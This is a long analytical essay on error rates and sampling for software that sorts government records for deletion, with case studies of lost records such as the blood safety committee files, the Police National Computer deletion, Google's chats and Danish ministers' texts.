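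A department with a disorganised drive would be in product A's position. As Kuppili Venkata and colleagues point out, it might not need the software if its staff could label tens of thousands of files by reading them. Some suppliers also saved money by skipping material, and one left out very large files. Skipped files can't count as mistakes in the software's score, but the department still has to deal with them.

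The results were worst for rare kinds of record. The archive keeps everything in its retention category 06, but the collection contained hardly any examples, so a model might never learn to recognize the category and would then reject every file in it. The team tried the usual remedy of training the model on more of the rare files and fewer of the common ones, but it made hardly any difference. Software that grouped files by similarity, without using labels, missed the rare categories altogether.

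If category 06 had 20 files in the test set and the model rejected all of them, overall recall would fall by less than half a percentage point. But an inquiry into the business that category covers would find no records.

### Three meanings of "0.6% error"

Anyone who quotes an error rate for deletions has to divide the number of mistakes by something. Let W be the number of wrong deletions, meaning valuable files that the software marks for destruction. Let N be all the files it sorts, D all the files it marks for destruction, and V all the valuable files. The same mistakes then give three different rates:

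- W/N is the share of all files that the software wrongly deletes.
- W/D is the share of its deletions that are wrong.
- W/V is the share of the valuable files that it loses, which is 100% minus its recall.

For the logistic regression model, W was about 430, N was 18,767, D was about 14,600 and V was 4,296. Its error rate was therefore 2.3% (W/N), 2.9% (W/D) or 10% (W/V), and a supplier could truthfully advertise any of the three. Historians and people conducting inquiries would mostly want the 10% figure.

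The Cabinet Office reports an error rate below 0.6% for its tool, which had reviewed 5.1 million files by early 2024 and marked 1,663,180 for the first batch of deletions. It does not say how many of the 5.1 million were valuable. If 5% were, which is the top of the usual range for paper records, that would be 255,000 files.

| If 0.6% means | Wrong deletions | Share of the valuable files lost |
|---|---|---|
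| W/N | 30,600 | 12% |
| W/D | 9,979 | 3.9% |
| W/V | 1,530 | 0.6% |

These are upper limits, since the department says the rate is probably lower than 0.6%. The middle row covers only the first batch, so its figure would grow with every later deletion.

The Cabinet Office's wording fits more than one of these readings. It calls a wrong deletion a "Type 1 error" and a false positive. In statistics, the rate of such errors is normally W/V, because only valuable files can be wrongly deleted. But the department also describes its limit as 1% or less of "files reviewed", which is W/N. The formula is in an image attached to the entry in the government's register of algorithms, not in the entry's text.

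W/N is the most natural reading of the words, and it allows the largest loss. The 1% limit that *AI Insights* later suggested is a share of valuable items, so it is W/V.

The choice of error measure matters more when valuable files are rare. If 1% of the 5.1 million files were valuable, an error rate of 0.6% measured as W/N could mean losing 30,600 of those 51,000 files, or 60%. If 15% were valuable, losing the same number would mean losing 4%.

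Under W/N or W/D, a program can even meet a 1% limit by deleting everything, as long as no more than 1% of the files are valuable. The Cabinet Office expects no more than 1% of icons and databases to be valuable, so a program that deleted every database would pass the test and lose every valuable one. If 1% of all the government's emails and documents were valuable, a 1% limit on W/N would permit the loss of every valuable one.

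### What a sample of 1,000 files can show

For a large collection, the Cabinet Office tests its tool on 1,000 random files. Suppose the 0.6% came from six wrong deletions in a sample of that size. At the usual 95% confidence level, six errors in 1,000 are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.2% to 1.3%, so the sample can't confirm that the rate is below 1%. To confirm that at the same confidence level, the team would need to find three errors or fewer.

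This version of the test is easier because it measures W/N. If 5% of files are valuable, a sample of 1,000 contains only about 50 valuable ones, and only those can be used to estimate W/V. Even if the tool kept all 50, it might still be losing up to about 6% of the valuable files in the whole collection, or roughly 15,000 of the 255,000. If all six errors were among those 50 files, the estimated loss would be 12%, and the true figure could be anywhere from about 5% to 24%.

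To show with 95% confidence that the tool loses less than 1% of the valuable files, the team would need a sample containing about 300 valuable files, and the tool would have to make no mistakes on them. If 5% of all files are valuable, that means labelling about 6,000 random files. The Cabinet Office estimates that one reviewer can handle 200,000 files a year, so one person could label the sample in a week and a half, which seems little work before deleting more than a million files. If only 1% of the files were valuable, the team would need to label 30,000, which would take one person about eight weeks.

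The department samples 10% of a smaller collection, which doesn't help because the uncertainty depends on the number of files in the sample and hardly at all on the share of the collection it covers. A collection of 2,000 files would get a sample of 200, and if that sample had no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 1.5%.

A team can sensibly adjust a word list that fails and test it again, but each retest needs a fresh sample. A list tuned until it passes on one set of files may owe its score to the peculiarities of those files. Even with fresh samples, each retest is another chance to pass by luck. A tool with a true error rate of 1.5% has about a 7% chance of showing fewer than ten errors in a random sample of 1,000, and so passing. If the team made five changes that had no effect and drew a new sample each time, the chance of at least one pass would be about 30%.

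Reviewers also mislabel some files. The Cabinet Office puts human error at about 1%, or about ten wrong labels in a sample of 1,000, which is more than the six errors the test is meant to count. Some of the tool's apparent mistakes may be the reviewers', and some of its wrong deletions may be counted as correct because a reviewer also thought the files were worthless. Two archivists could label each file separately and a third could settle disagreements, which is practical for a few thousand files.

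### How often people get it wrong

Kuppili Venkata and colleagues could not say whether 90% recall was good, because they had no figures for human reviewers. The best evidence on human reviewers comes from Virginia, where a senior state archivist, Roger Christman, read 401,960 emails from the administration of former governor Tim Kaine. He first picked out the emails under a legal hold connected with the Virginia Tech shooting, then divided the rest into archival records and others, and finally marked which archival records the public could not yet see.

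At least two years later, he judged a sample of 2,798 of the emails again without seeing his earlier decisions (Cormack and Grossman, 2017, *Navigating Imprecision in Relevance Assessments on the Road to Total Recall*). His second decision differed from his first on 901 of them. After another two months he judged those a third time, again blind, and the researchers treated his third decision as correct.

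By that standard, his original review had found 89% of the archival emails, and 84% of the emails he had kept were archival. He had therefore wrongly rejected about one archival email in nine, or roughly 15,000, which was about 4% of all the emails he read. Of the emails he labeled archival in at least one of his first two reviews, he labeled only 60% archival in both.

He did much better on the legal hold, where the question was whether an email concerned a particular shooting. His original review found 97% of the relevant emails, and his first two reviews overlapped by 81%. Archival value is a vaguer idea, and Christman said the last round of judgements had been challenging. Some of his disagreements with himself were probably slips, and others were cases a careful person could decide either way.

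Reviewers who differ in background agree much less. Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, analysed a review of 45,004 documents from the American opioid lawsuits. Junior contract lawyers read all of them, and an expert independently read a random 1,000. The lawyers rejected 34% of the documents that the expert thought relevant, and the expert rejected 61% of those that the lawyers accepted. In earlier studies of professional reviewers, two reviewers both accepted only 16% to 35% of the documents that at least one of them accepted.

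These results make the Cabinet Office's 1% hard to interpret. Like the tool's 0.6%, it could be a share of all files, of deletions or of valuable files. If it is W/N, it should be compared with Christman's 4%, though his emails held far more archival material than an ordinary drive, so he had more chances to lose something. If it is W/V, the Cabinet Office reviewers' error rate was about one-eleventh of his, which seems unlikely.

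People and software do better together. In a simulation based on Christman's decisions, software ranked the emails by how likely they were to be archival, showed him the most likely ones first, and learned from each answer until it was finding few new archival emails. Where he and the software disagreed, he looked again. This would have matched his original recall (90% against 89%) and raised precision from 84% to 89%. It would have saved little work, because so many emails were archival that he would still have read 332,410 of the 381,819. For the legal hold, where relevant emails were scarce, he would have read only a tenth.

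The Library of Virginia later used this kind of software on another batch of Kaine's email. Page, in *The elephant in the room*, reports that one archivist found about 27,000 archival emails by reading 45,000 out of 175,000. The number missed depends on how many of the 130,000 unread emails were archival. If 1% were, the archivist found about 95% of the archival emails in the batch. If 5% were, the figure falls to about 81%.

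### What American courts accept

In American lawsuits, each side may have to search millions of documents and hand over the relevant ones. For more than a decade, courts have let software do much of the searching, which lawyers call technology-assisted review. Lawyers estimate the software's recall, and they often read a random sample of the documents it rejected. The share of relevant documents in that sample is called elusion, and it is an estimate of W/D.

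The parties sometimes disagree about this check. In *City of Rockford et al. v. Mallinckrodt ARD Inc. et al*, a case against a drug company, the plaintiffs wanted a random sample of the "null set", the documents the search had left out. The defendants proposed instead that the two sides talk if the plaintiffs reasonably believed that some category of document was missing. That would have required the plaintiffs to guess what they had not seen. The judge ordered the sample.

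In litigation, the legal duty to make a reasonable search often becomes a target such as 75% recall, according to BCS's *Information Retrieval Evaluation*, slides from November 2025. Applied to the Cabinet Office's collection, that target would allow the loss of 63,750 of the assumed 255,000 valuable files, about twice the worst case in the table above. Courts can accept this because the rejected documents still exist. The other side has a strong incentive to look for gaps, and a judge can order another search if one is found. A department that deletes its rejected files needs a much higher recall, and it has to take its sample before the deletion.

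Courts now treat generative AI in much the same way. In June 2026 Laurel Beeler, a federal magistrate judge in California, considered LinkedIn's plan to let an AI tool, Relativity aiR, make the final decision on which documents were relevant. She treated the tool as a form of technology-assisted review and refused all three of the plaintiffs' demands about it, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Federal Magistrate Judge Treats LinkedIn’s Relativity aiR Workflow as TAR*. Her order does not bind other courts.

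When one side plans to use such a tool, opponents often ask for its error rates and elusion estimates. Beeler held that they must first point to a specific deficiency, according to Law360's *Discovery Ruling Shows How Extant Rules Mesh With AI Tools*. That rule seems workable between opponents who already hold some of each other's documents, but it would suit records disposal badly because the people who might later need a deleted file usually don't know it existed. In the New York Law Journal's *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles* (2026), lawyers argued that LinkedIn's process, including its sampling and validation, made its use of the tool defensible.

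A department could easily copy the elusion test. If it read 1,000 random files from the first 1,663,180 that the Cabinet Office's tool proposed to delete and found nothing valuable, it could be 95% confident that no more than about 0.3% of those 1,663,180 files were valuable. The tool could still wrongly delete up to about 5,000 files, or 2% of the valuable ones. This guarantee would be weaker than the one "0.6% error" appears to offer, but its meaning would be clear to the department.

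### What language models have achieved

In *ArcGPT*, Zhang, Hou and colleagues (2023) trained a language model on Chinese archival documents and tested it on predicting how long 250 files should be kept. It reached 93% precision and 80% recall. An older kind of model, which can classify text but not write it, reached 72% precision and 95% recall on the same files. The older model would have been safer for deciding what to destroy because its recall was higher.

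A trial that began no earlier than 2025 at the New Zealand museum Te Papa had a 75% success rate, which would put 8,000 of the museum's 32,000 records in the wrong class. But Watkins and Twist were choosing between many classes, several of which lead to permanent keeping. A model that confuses two of those classes sends a record to the wrong institution without destroying it. At most 25% of the records would therefore be wrongly destroyed, and the real figure could be much lower.

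The largest recent comparison comes from litigation. In June 2026 the law firm Redgrave reported that Relativity aiR had found 87.7% of the relevant opioid documents, against 64.4% for an older machine-learning tool from the same company. The expert's random sample of 1,000 documents contained only 73 relevant ones, of which aiR found 64 and the older tool found 47. Because the sample had so few relevant documents, aiR's true recall (the share of relevant documents it finds) could be anywhere from 78% to 94%.

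Cormack and Grossman object that Redgrave set the two tools different tasks. For the older tool, it counted a document only if the junior lawyers also accepted it. They had rejected a third of the documents the expert wanted, so the older tool could not have found more than about 66% of them. Under the same rule, the AI tool would have found 59.5%. Without the rule, the older tool would have found 97%, but only by selecting more than three-quarters of the collection.

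They also tested their own method, which learned from 2,000 of the junior lawyers' decisions and did about as well as the AI tool. It took eight seconds to train and run once the documents were in a form it could use. They have an interest in that result, but it matters to records offices because labelling 2,000 files takes a few days. Their method also ranks the documents, so a department can decide how far down the list to keep files. The AI tool offered only two useful settings, strict and liberal, and no principled way to choose between them.

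For government papers, the closest recent test is of sensitivity review. Larooij and Graus (2026), in *To Redact, or not to Redact?*, asked models to find sentences in Clinton-era White House documents that revealed officials' private deliberations. Of 4,502 sentences, 1,291 did. The best older classifier had found 71% of these, with 73% precision. A small model that an agency could run on its own computers found 80%, with 54% precision, and a cheap commercial model from Google did about the same. Both models are modest, and stronger ones would probably do better.

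The small model's recall ranged from 40% to 80% depending only on how the researchers phrased the task and arranged the steps. Adding copies of the model to check its answers lowered recall. One copy, reasoning step by step, found 75% of the sensitive sentences. When a second copy criticised its answers and a third settled any disagreement, recall fell to 48%. When the third copy chose the critic's answer, the change correctly added 129 sentences to those marked sensitive but wrongly removed 476. A records office that had a second model check every decision to keep a file could lose valuable records in the same way. It would do better to let the second model overrule only decisions to delete.

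### What better models can and cannot change

Stronger models should remove many of the errors in The National Archives' test. A model given a written description of category 06 needs few or no labelled examples, which also removes most of product A's difficulty.

But errors in the labels used to test a model limit how well it can score. Suppose a model matched all of Christman's final judgements, and a department tested it against his original review. The model would keep only 84% of the emails he had first marked archival, so the department would conclude that it was losing 16% of the valuable records. The model would also appear to keep about 15,000 worthless emails, all of which Christman had wrongly rejected at first. Once models make fewer mistakes than reviewers do, most of the errors that ordinary tests count against them will be the reviewers' errors.

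To get round this, the researchers had Christman look again at the cases where his reviews disagreed. A department could likewise ask its archivists to reconsider every file on which they and the model differ, without telling them whether they or the model had marked it for keeping. That would improve the labels, but it would miss mistakes that the archivists and the model shared.

Better models do not remove the need for a random sample either. Suppose a strong model rereads the 1,663,180 files due for deletion and flags 20,000 as doubtful. Archivists read a random 1,000 of these and find 50 valuable ones, so the department keeps all 20,000, which probably saves about 1,000 valuable files. The archivists then read a random 1,000 of the other 1,643,180 files and find none that are valuable. At 95% confidence, up to 0.3% of those files, or about 4,900, could still be valuable. To bring that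 limit down to about 500, people would have to read 10,000 of them and find none valuable, however good the model was.

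## Which records have been lost, and how

An error rate measures what share of its valuable records an institution loses, but overseers also need to know which ones. Suppose a department wrongly destroys 10% of its valuable files. If the losses are random, an inquiry into any subject will still find about nine in ten of the relevant files. If the department instead loses every file on one subject, an inquiry into that subject will find nothing, and nobody else will notice a problem.

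In the best-documented losses, records disappeared in groups because one instruction, program or phone setting covered all of them. In the 1990s, Britain's Department of Health destroyed 14 consecutive volumes about the safety of blood because somebody had marked all of them for destruction. If the department had made independent mistakes at a rate of 10%, it would have expected to lose one or two of the 14, and the chance of losing them all would have been one in 100 trillion (0.1¹⁴).

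### The blood safety committee's files

In the 1970s and 1980s, treatment with contaminated blood infected thousands of British patients with HIV or hepatitis C, and about 3,000 people died. Patients wanted to know why Britain had started screening donated blood for hepatitis C later than other developed countries. Much of the evidence was in the minutes and papers of the Advisory Committee on the Virological Safety of Blood, which made the main recommendations on screening. The Department of Health kept them in volumes 4 to 17 of one file series, covering May 1989 to February 1992.

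When an office finished with a paper file, a fairly junior manager decided whether to destroy it or keep it for review. A slip called a docket went into a separate index. Official guidance from 1971 called for a first review within five years and a second review of the surviving files after 25 years. Files on how the government made policy should normally have lasted until the second review.

The Department of Health's *Hepatitis C Litigation* (2000), an internal audit, used the dockets to trace what had happened. In February and March 1993 staff closed the files and marked each one for review five years after its last document, which was normal. In July, before any review was due, somebody marked all 14 volumes for destruction and sent them to the department's records office. The periods before destruction ranged from one year to four and a half, and the auditors could not find out why they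 differed. Volumes 1 to 3 had long review periods and survived.

According to the Infected Blood Inquiry's *The Report* (2024), the records office destroyed volume 4 on 29 September 1994, almost ten months before its review date. It destroyed the other volumes between October 1997 and November 1998. The audit's dates are a few months earlier.

The department had a chance to save most of the series. In June 1995 one of its doctors, who was collecting papers for expected hepatitis C claims, told a departmental solicitor that volume 4 had apparently gone. The other 13 volumes stayed in the records office for more than two years, but nobody recalled them. The Inquiry thinks they would probably have survived if somebody had.

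The committee's chairman had kept his own set, partly because he expected lawsuits. After he retired in August 1999, that set disappeared too, apparently in an office clear-out. Three months later the department learned that claimants' lawyers wanted the papers. It recovered many of them, but not all, from other people's copies, including some that its own barrister had kept.

### Two explanations from the same dockets

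The auditors concluded that an inexperienced staff member had most likely marked the files without knowing how important they were. The department was reorganising at the time, and two experienced people had left the section.

The Inquiry rejected this explanation and found it more likely than not that a civil servant had authorised the destruction because the files dealt with delays in hepatitis C screening. If so, it said, the destruction was a deliberate attempt to make the truth harder to reveal. The Inquiry called its conclusion tentative and could not identify the civil servant.

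The surviving paperwork could not show whether the official responsible was careless or dishonest, because either would have left the same marks. The dockets show what was ordered and when, but not who gave the order or why. The initials on some of them probably belong to the person at the records office who confirmed the destruction. The office's destruction certificates gave only the weight of the paper.

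By 2000, the witnesses who might have filled the gap had hazy memories. The auditors also didn't interview the committee's chairman or the doctor who had been its secretary, although the department's barrister had suggested both. The auditors wanted to learn lessons without blaming anyone, but the Inquiry thought they could not prevent a repeat without first finding out why somebody had marked the files.

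So the Inquiry reasoned that muddle would have damaged files on many subjects, whereas only the files on infected blood lawsuits seemed to have suffered such heavy losses. It also noted that by 1990, when people with haemophilia were suing over HIV, the department was missing many papers on their first complaint, the government's failure to make Britain self-sufficient in blood products. Both sets of missing papers concerned matters on which the government was most vulnerable. Officials in the department had also come to believe, without checking, that patients had received the best treatment available.

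The Inquiry accepted some evidence against a plot. So many copies turned up elsewhere that it thought a plot "from the top" almost impossible. The department's barrister said no official had ever struck him as evasive.

The Inquiry's argument against muddle depends on somebody having looked for wrongly destroyed files on other subjects, which weakens it. The department's lawyers said in 2000 that they had handled three other major group cases without a similar loss. That supports the Inquiry, though three is a small number. The destruction dates fit concealment poorly, because somebody hiding evidence had little reason to leave 13 volumes in storage until 1997 or 1998, while the department's lawyers were preparing for the case in which those volumes mattered. The Inquiry was more convincing in finding that the auditors had no real evidence for attributing the destruction to an inexperienced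 official.

### A coding error in the police database

The Police National Computer is the main store of British criminal records. Police forces also use it to record arrests that end in "no further action", and the law limits how long they may keep some of these records. The Home Office, which runs the system, wanted new code that would record such cases better and delete records it could not legally keep.

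The *Independent Review Summary of Lessons Learned Report* (Hogan-Howe, McKinnon and Paton, 2021) describes a slow process. The law changed in 2003, the police asked for new code in 2007, and the Home Office approved the programme in 2011. A team began work in 2019 and installed the code in February 2020, but did not run it until November. The code scheduled records for deletion the following January.

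On 9 January 2021, an automated process deleted the wrong records from the UK's Police National Computer (PNC). *2021 Statement on the Deletion of PNC Records* (Malthouse, 2021), the policing minister's statement to Parliament, reports that the PNC lost 209,550 offence records linked to 112,697 people, and that 15,089 of those people had no records left in the system. The deletions spread the same day to two linked databases, which lost 26,329 DNA records and 195 full sets of fingerprints. The fault also left in place some records that the Home Office should have deleted.

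The teams that ran the DNA and fingerprint databases reported the problem. The police computer team wrongly gave the all-clear after the first alert, and did not fully understand what had happened until Monday. Hogan-Howe and his colleagues could not say when the police computer team would have noticed the problem without the other two teams. The Home Office took until 7 February to send police forces a list of the affected records.

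The cause was a single programming error, but the reviewers put more blame on the way the team worked. Staff had followed review procedures loosely or not at all, and never tested some parts of the change. The manager responsible for checking the tests appeared not to have done so, and nobody could find the supporting documents. Team members had worked together so long that they tended to accept each other's work, and their leaders were poorly placed to challenge it. In the Public Accounts Committee's *Oral evidence* (2021), the Home Office's top official blamed human error, not the age of the system, which dates from 1974.

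Hogan-Howe and his colleagues made 21 recommendations, and the Home Office and the police accepted all of them. Two of them might each have caught this error. One was that the system should automatically suspend any process that tries to delete more than a set number of records, and the other was that any change left waiting should go through a new risk assessment every four weeks.

The Home Office still had backups, and Malthouse (2021) reported that it had restored every deleted record by 24 May. Staff had to put the last few back by hand. In the meantime the police used other databases, and the reviewers found no sign that anybody had come to harm or escaped justice.

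Accounts differed on what the code had deleted. In the House of Commons debate *Police National Computer* (2021), held nine days after the deletion, an MP quoted a police letter saying that some of the lost DNA records belonged to people convicted of serious offences. Malthouse later said that the system had lost no conviction records. Both statements may be true, since the DNA database is separate from the conviction records.

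The error affected only records, mostly from before 2011, of people the police had arrested but taken no further action against. Most of these records will never matter, but some would matter a great deal if the same person became a suspect again. The MP gave the example of domestic abuse, where records of earlier arrests can help the police protect a victim.

### Google's chats

When a timer deletes messages, nobody reviews them first, so the losses depend on who uses the system and what they say there. In Google's internal chat program, messages sent with the history switched off, which staff called "Vegas mode", disappeared after 24 hours. According to the news site PYMNTS, Kent Walker, the company's chief legal officer, recommended in a 2008 memo that employees switch the history off.

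Epic Games, which makes the video game Fortnite, sued Google over Google's app store, as did app users and dozens of US states. In March 2023 James Donato, a federal judge in California, ruled that Google had been free to choose any retention period for chat but had to keep relevant messages once it faced lawsuits. Courthouse News quotes him as writing that Google "fell strikingly short" on that duty.

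Google sent its employees legal hold notices but largely left them to decide which chats were relevant, according to Sidley's *In re Google Play Store Antitrust Litigation*. Some who received the notice kept their chat history off. eDiscovery Today's *Google Sanctioned for Google Chat Spoliation* (2023) reports that Google produced about 52,271 more chats when Judge Donato told it to, and that staff worried in some internal messages about lawsuits and the risk of keeping chats. Donato concluded that Google had meant to keep the lost messages out of the case, according to MLex's *Google sanctioned in US Play Store antitrust litigation* (2023).

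Because no court could recover the messages, Donato favoured telling jurors that they could assume the missing chats would have hurt Google, a remedy that Edelman quotes in *Google Discovery Violations in In re Google Digital Advertising Antitrust Litigation*. The jury found against Google in December 2023, though nobody can tell how much the missing chats affected the verdict. The US District Court for the Northern District of California (2024) repeated in a July 2024 order that Google had "willfully failed to preserve" them.

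Two other federal judges criticised Google over the lost chats but did not penalise it for them. Amit Mehta, who found in August 2024 that Google had illegally monopolised internet search, dealt with the chats in three pages at the end of a 286-page opinion, PYMNTS noted. Leonie Brinkema ruled against Google over its advertising technology in April 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Google Illegally Monopolized Ad Tech Markets, Judge Says* quotes her on the company's "systemic disregard" for the rules of evidence. IPWatchdog's *In Latest Antitrust Blow for Google, Judge Finds Search Giant Monopolizes Certain* (2025) reports that she declined to punish it "at this juncture" but said she was not condoning the loss.

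The government won both cases on the evidence that survived. In a weaker case, it might have lost because the messages were missing, and its lawyers would have had more trouble showing that those messages mattered.

These losses were probably far from random. Google's staff could switch the history off for individual chats, and employees had the most reason to do so when they expected a conversation to look bad in court. Deleting every tenth chat would have destroyed far less of what the plaintiffs wanted.

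### The Danish prime minister's texts

In November 2020 the Danish government ordered farmers to kill all the country's mink, because the animals were spreading a mutated coronavirus. The order turned out to have no legal basis, and parliament set up a commission to find out what ministers and officials had known. Unlike most earlier Danish inquiries, the commission asked for text messages as well as emails.

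Danish Prime Minister Mette Frederiksen's phone automatically deleted her texts after 30 days. She said her ministry had advised this for security reasons and that the setting dated from summer 2020, before the mink cull, according to The Local's *Why are Danish PM Frederiksen’s deleted mink texts causing controversy?* (2021). Three of her close advisers also had no texts to provide.

The dates in Statsministeriet's *Statsministerens besvarelse af spørgsmål nr. 21 (UFO alm. del)* (2021), a written answer from the prime minister's office, show how little time there was to save the messages. Frederiksen announced the cull on 4 November. Her phone would have deleted that day's messages around 4 December, and the parties in parliament agreed to hold an inquiry on 10 December. A hold imposed that day would have saved messages from 10 November onwards, but not those from the week of the decision.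 Parliament set up the commission on 23 April 2021, and three days later it asked ministries to stop all deletion. By then every text from the period under investigation had been deleted.

On 28 April the prime minister's office asked its staff not to delete anything relevant, but it left their phones, and hers, set to delete texts after 30 days. It had no central store for texts, although at the time it was keeping all current employees' emails, including deleted ones, for 68 years.

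Several attempts to recover the texts failed. The justice ministry's IT staff had no usable backups, and the state IT agency did not store anything from work phones. In October 2021 the ministries took the unusual step of asking police technicians for help, but the technicians could not recover the texts either.

Four years later a newly reported note of a phone call raised doubts about the search. The note shows that the military intelligence service would have focused more on computers that the phones might have connected to, and would have interviewed the ministries' IT managers. The police had not checked whether they had received the right devices. The justice minister replied in *Besvarelse af spørgsmål nr. 57 (Alm. del) fra Folketingets Retsudvalg* (Hummelgaard, 2025) that officials had considered where copies might be and had no reason to think that any were on computers. The intelligence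 service had said in December 2021 that it would have used the same method as the police, on the assumption that the police had all the relevant devices.

The commission's report criticised the deletion, The Local reported. But the justice ministry maintained that automatic deletion was allowed as long as staff filed any message the rules required them to. In its view the rules rarely require filing a text, so officials could lawfully let nearly all of them be deleted.

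The rules changed after the inquiry. In its *Retningslinjer for statslige myndigheders opbevaring af SMS-beskeder mv* (2024), Justitsministeriet tells state bodies to have ordinary staff keep work texts for five years, managers for ten, and ministers, their special advisers and permanent secretaries for 25. The ministry wants somebody to copy the last group's messages regularly, perhaps once a month. Ordinary staff's texts last only until they change phones or leave, if either happens within the five years. If a junior engineer texts a warning and gets a new phone the next month, the warning will probably be lost, much as it would be under a rule that keeps senior mailboxes and deletes the rest.

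Even a hold issued in time can fail to reach anyone. On 3 April 2018 the British Cabinet Office tried to email departments asking them to keep everything relevant to the Infected Blood Inquiry, but a fault in the group address stopped the email from going out. Staff did not send another until 11 June, as PoliticsHome's *Labour fury as minister unable to say whether contaminated blood scandal documents* (2018) recounts. The minister responsible said the mistake had done no actual harm, but in October the courts service and the Legal Aid Agency were still checking whether they had destroyed anything in those ten weeks.

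### Records destroyed under the rules

Some records were lost without any mistake or breach of procedure at the time. In 2010 the Home Office destroyed thousands of landing cards that recorded when people from the Caribbean and elsewhere in the Commonwealth arrived in Britain in the 1950s and 1960s. Officials had approved the destruction the year before. The department later cited data protection law and said the cards had little value as proof of residence.

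During the 2010s the government toughened the checks that employers already had to make on new staff's right to work in Britain, required landlords in England to make similar checks, and tightened the rules on charging migrants for hospital care. Many of the Windrush generation, named after the ship that brought an early group in 1948, had lived in Britain legally since childhood but had no documents to show it. Some lost jobs, homes or medical care, and the Home Office detained or deported others. The destruction of the cards became widely known only in April 2018, when a former Home Office employee told the *Guardian*.

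A dated landing card would have been useful evidence for many Commonwealth citizens who had settled before 1973, because they generally had a right to stay. The Home Office was right that a card proved only arrival, not continuous residence. Some people could use other records, such as the ships' passenger lists at The National Archives, which run to 1960. Nobody knows how many people a surviving card would have helped.

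The cards were of little use to the office that held them, and they mattered to the people named on them largely because of later rules. A reviewer who carefully applied the rules in force in 2009 could easily have made the same choice. The staff who still consulted the cards might have seen that they were worth keeping.

The Home Office had also lost files that might have concerned organised child abuse. In 2014 the home secretary asked Peter Wanless, who ran the children's charity NSPCC, and Richard Whittam, a barrister, to examine the department's earlier search for papers from 1979 to 1999. That search had identified 114 potentially relevant files as missing, destroyed or untraceable. Wanless and Whittam found nothing to show that anybody had removed files to protect abusers, but they could not rule it out because the filing system of the time recorded too little about what had happened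 to each file. Routine destruction under the rules could explain these losses, though not the loss of the blood committee's files, but a cover-up would have left much the same gaps.

It can also be hard to identify afterwards which rule a record was destroyed under. Lord Owen, health minister from 1974 to 1976, asked for his old ministerial papers, and according to a 1988 note in his files, the department had destroyed them as "Normal procedure after 10 years". However, the guidance that the Infected Blood Inquiry describes called for reviews at five and 25 years, and for ministers' official papers to go through the same approved procedures as other records. In 2004 the department told him that its review of the subject did not cover why the papers were destroyed.

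### How the cases compare

| Records | Cause | Time from loss to discovery | Recoverable? | Who was harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood committee files | Someone marked them for destruction, by mistake or on purpose | About 8 months for one volume, 1 to 2½ years for the rest | Partly, from other people's copies | Infected patients and their families |
| Police records | Error in deletion code | 2 days | Fully, from backups | Nobody, as far as reviewers could tell |
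| Google chats | 24-hour timer that staff could turn off | Up to 15 years before a court ruled on the practice | No, if the history was off | Companies, states and consumers suing Google |
| Danish texts | 30-day timer | About 9 months | No | Mink farmers and the public |
| Landing cards | Approved disposal | 8 years before it was widely known | No, though other records sometimes helped | Long-settled Commonwealth citizens |
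| Home Office abuse files | Unknown, possibly routine disposal | Unknown, possibly decades | Mostly not | People who had reported abuse, and anyone wrongly suspected of a cover-up |

The police noticed their loss within two days because other teams used the same data every day. Almost nobody uses a closed policy file or an old landing card until a dispute begins, and by then the backups are usually gone too. The records that overseers need are therefore among the least likely to be noticed missing in time to restore them.

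The table doesn't show how often institutions lose valuable records. Most of these losses came to light because of a lawsuit, an inquiry or a leak, so the table mostly covers contested subjects. Suppose a department holds files on 1,000 subjects, wrongly destroys those on 20 chosen at random, and later faces questions about 30. The chance that anyone discovers even one of the losses is only about 46%. Any loss discovered this way would concern a contested subject and look suspicious, even though all 20 were accidents.

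This is another reason for caution about the Infected Blood Inquiry's argument from the pattern of losses. It doesn't show that the losses were accidental, since people also have a motive to destroy evidence on contested subjects. Telling accidental loss from deliberate destruction would require knowing which uncontested files were also lost.

### What carries over to software that sorts files

None of these losses involved AI. The police code was an ordinary program, timers deleted the messages, and people made the other decisions on paper. But classifiers and word lists share some of the same weaknesses.

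The closest parallel is the police deletion. One mistake in a word list or a language model's instructions can affect every file of some kind, and a general test may not reveal it. If the 14 blood volumes had been among the 5.1 million files that the Cabinet Office's tool reviewed, a random sample of 1,000 would have had about a 0.3% chance of including any of them. The department would also have been worse off than the police, because the tool's deletions are permanent.

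Software could also have prevented some of the older losses. The department's auditors mentioned a planned electronic system that would detect inconsistent markings within a series of volumes and return any marked for destruction to the office that sent them. Because volumes 1 to 3 were marked for long review, the system would probably have prevented the destruction of volumes 4 to 17. A current language model would very probably classify a committee's minutes on screening blood for viruses as a record of policy-making, even if the official in charge was inexperienced.

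Software might have helped settle the dispute between the auditors and the Inquiry. If a program had recommended keeping the files and an official had overruled it, ignorance would have been a much weaker explanation. If somebody had changed the program's instructions so that it rejected papers on hepatitis, the department's record of the change, if it kept one, could have shown who did it.

Automated classification is harder to apply to messages on deletion timers, because the timers can delete them before any software sorts them. A program that searched accounts for warnings once a year would find nothing in a chat deleted after 24 hours. It would have to read messages as people sent them, and the institution would have to accept that much monitoring of its staff.

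## Who sets the disposal rules and who can challenge them

Institutions usually write the rules for destroying the evidence that others will later use to judge them. Google chose the 24-hour deletion timer on its chats, and the Home Office approved the destruction of its landing cards. When outsiders have challenged such rules, judges and commissioners have often made the institution give better reasons, but they have seldom been able to recover lost records.

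### The FBI's files

From the 1940s the US National Archives let the FBI destroy files from its field offices, although archivists had read hardly any of them. Steinwall (1986), in *Appraisal and the FBI Files Case*, explains that the FBI had led the archivists to believe its Washington headquarters held the same information in copies or summaries. In 1945 and 1946 the archivists looked at a few files that the FBI had picked, and then at none until 1978. The FBI's former head of records said that J. Edgar Hoover, its director until 1972, let nobody outside the bureau see raw files.

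In 1975 the archivists agreed that FBI field offices could destroy ten-year-old files on cases that had led to no prosecution. But prosecutors sometimes drop a case because investigators have broken the law. The historian Athan Theoharis cited an espionage case in which the Justice Department dropped the charges after learning that the FBI had gathered evidence illegally. Letting field offices destroy such files tends to remove evidence of the FBI's own misconduct, even if nobody intends that.

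Between October 1976 and September 1978 the FBI destroyed about 710,000 cubic feet of field office material, or roughly 70% of it. About 300,000 cubic feet remained in 1979. Americans were then using a strengthened Freedom of Information Act to ask for their FBI files, and an agent told the *Wall Street Journal* that the FBI was destroying files because "they had to cough them up". The former head of records denied any connection between the requests and the destruction.

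In June 1979 a group that included the American Friends Service Committee (a Quaker organisation), historians, journalists and the sons of Julius and Ethel Rosenberg sued to stop the destruction. Judge Harold Greene halted it in January 1980. The government appealed his later orders, arguing that Congress had left records decisions to the agencies and that courts could not review them.

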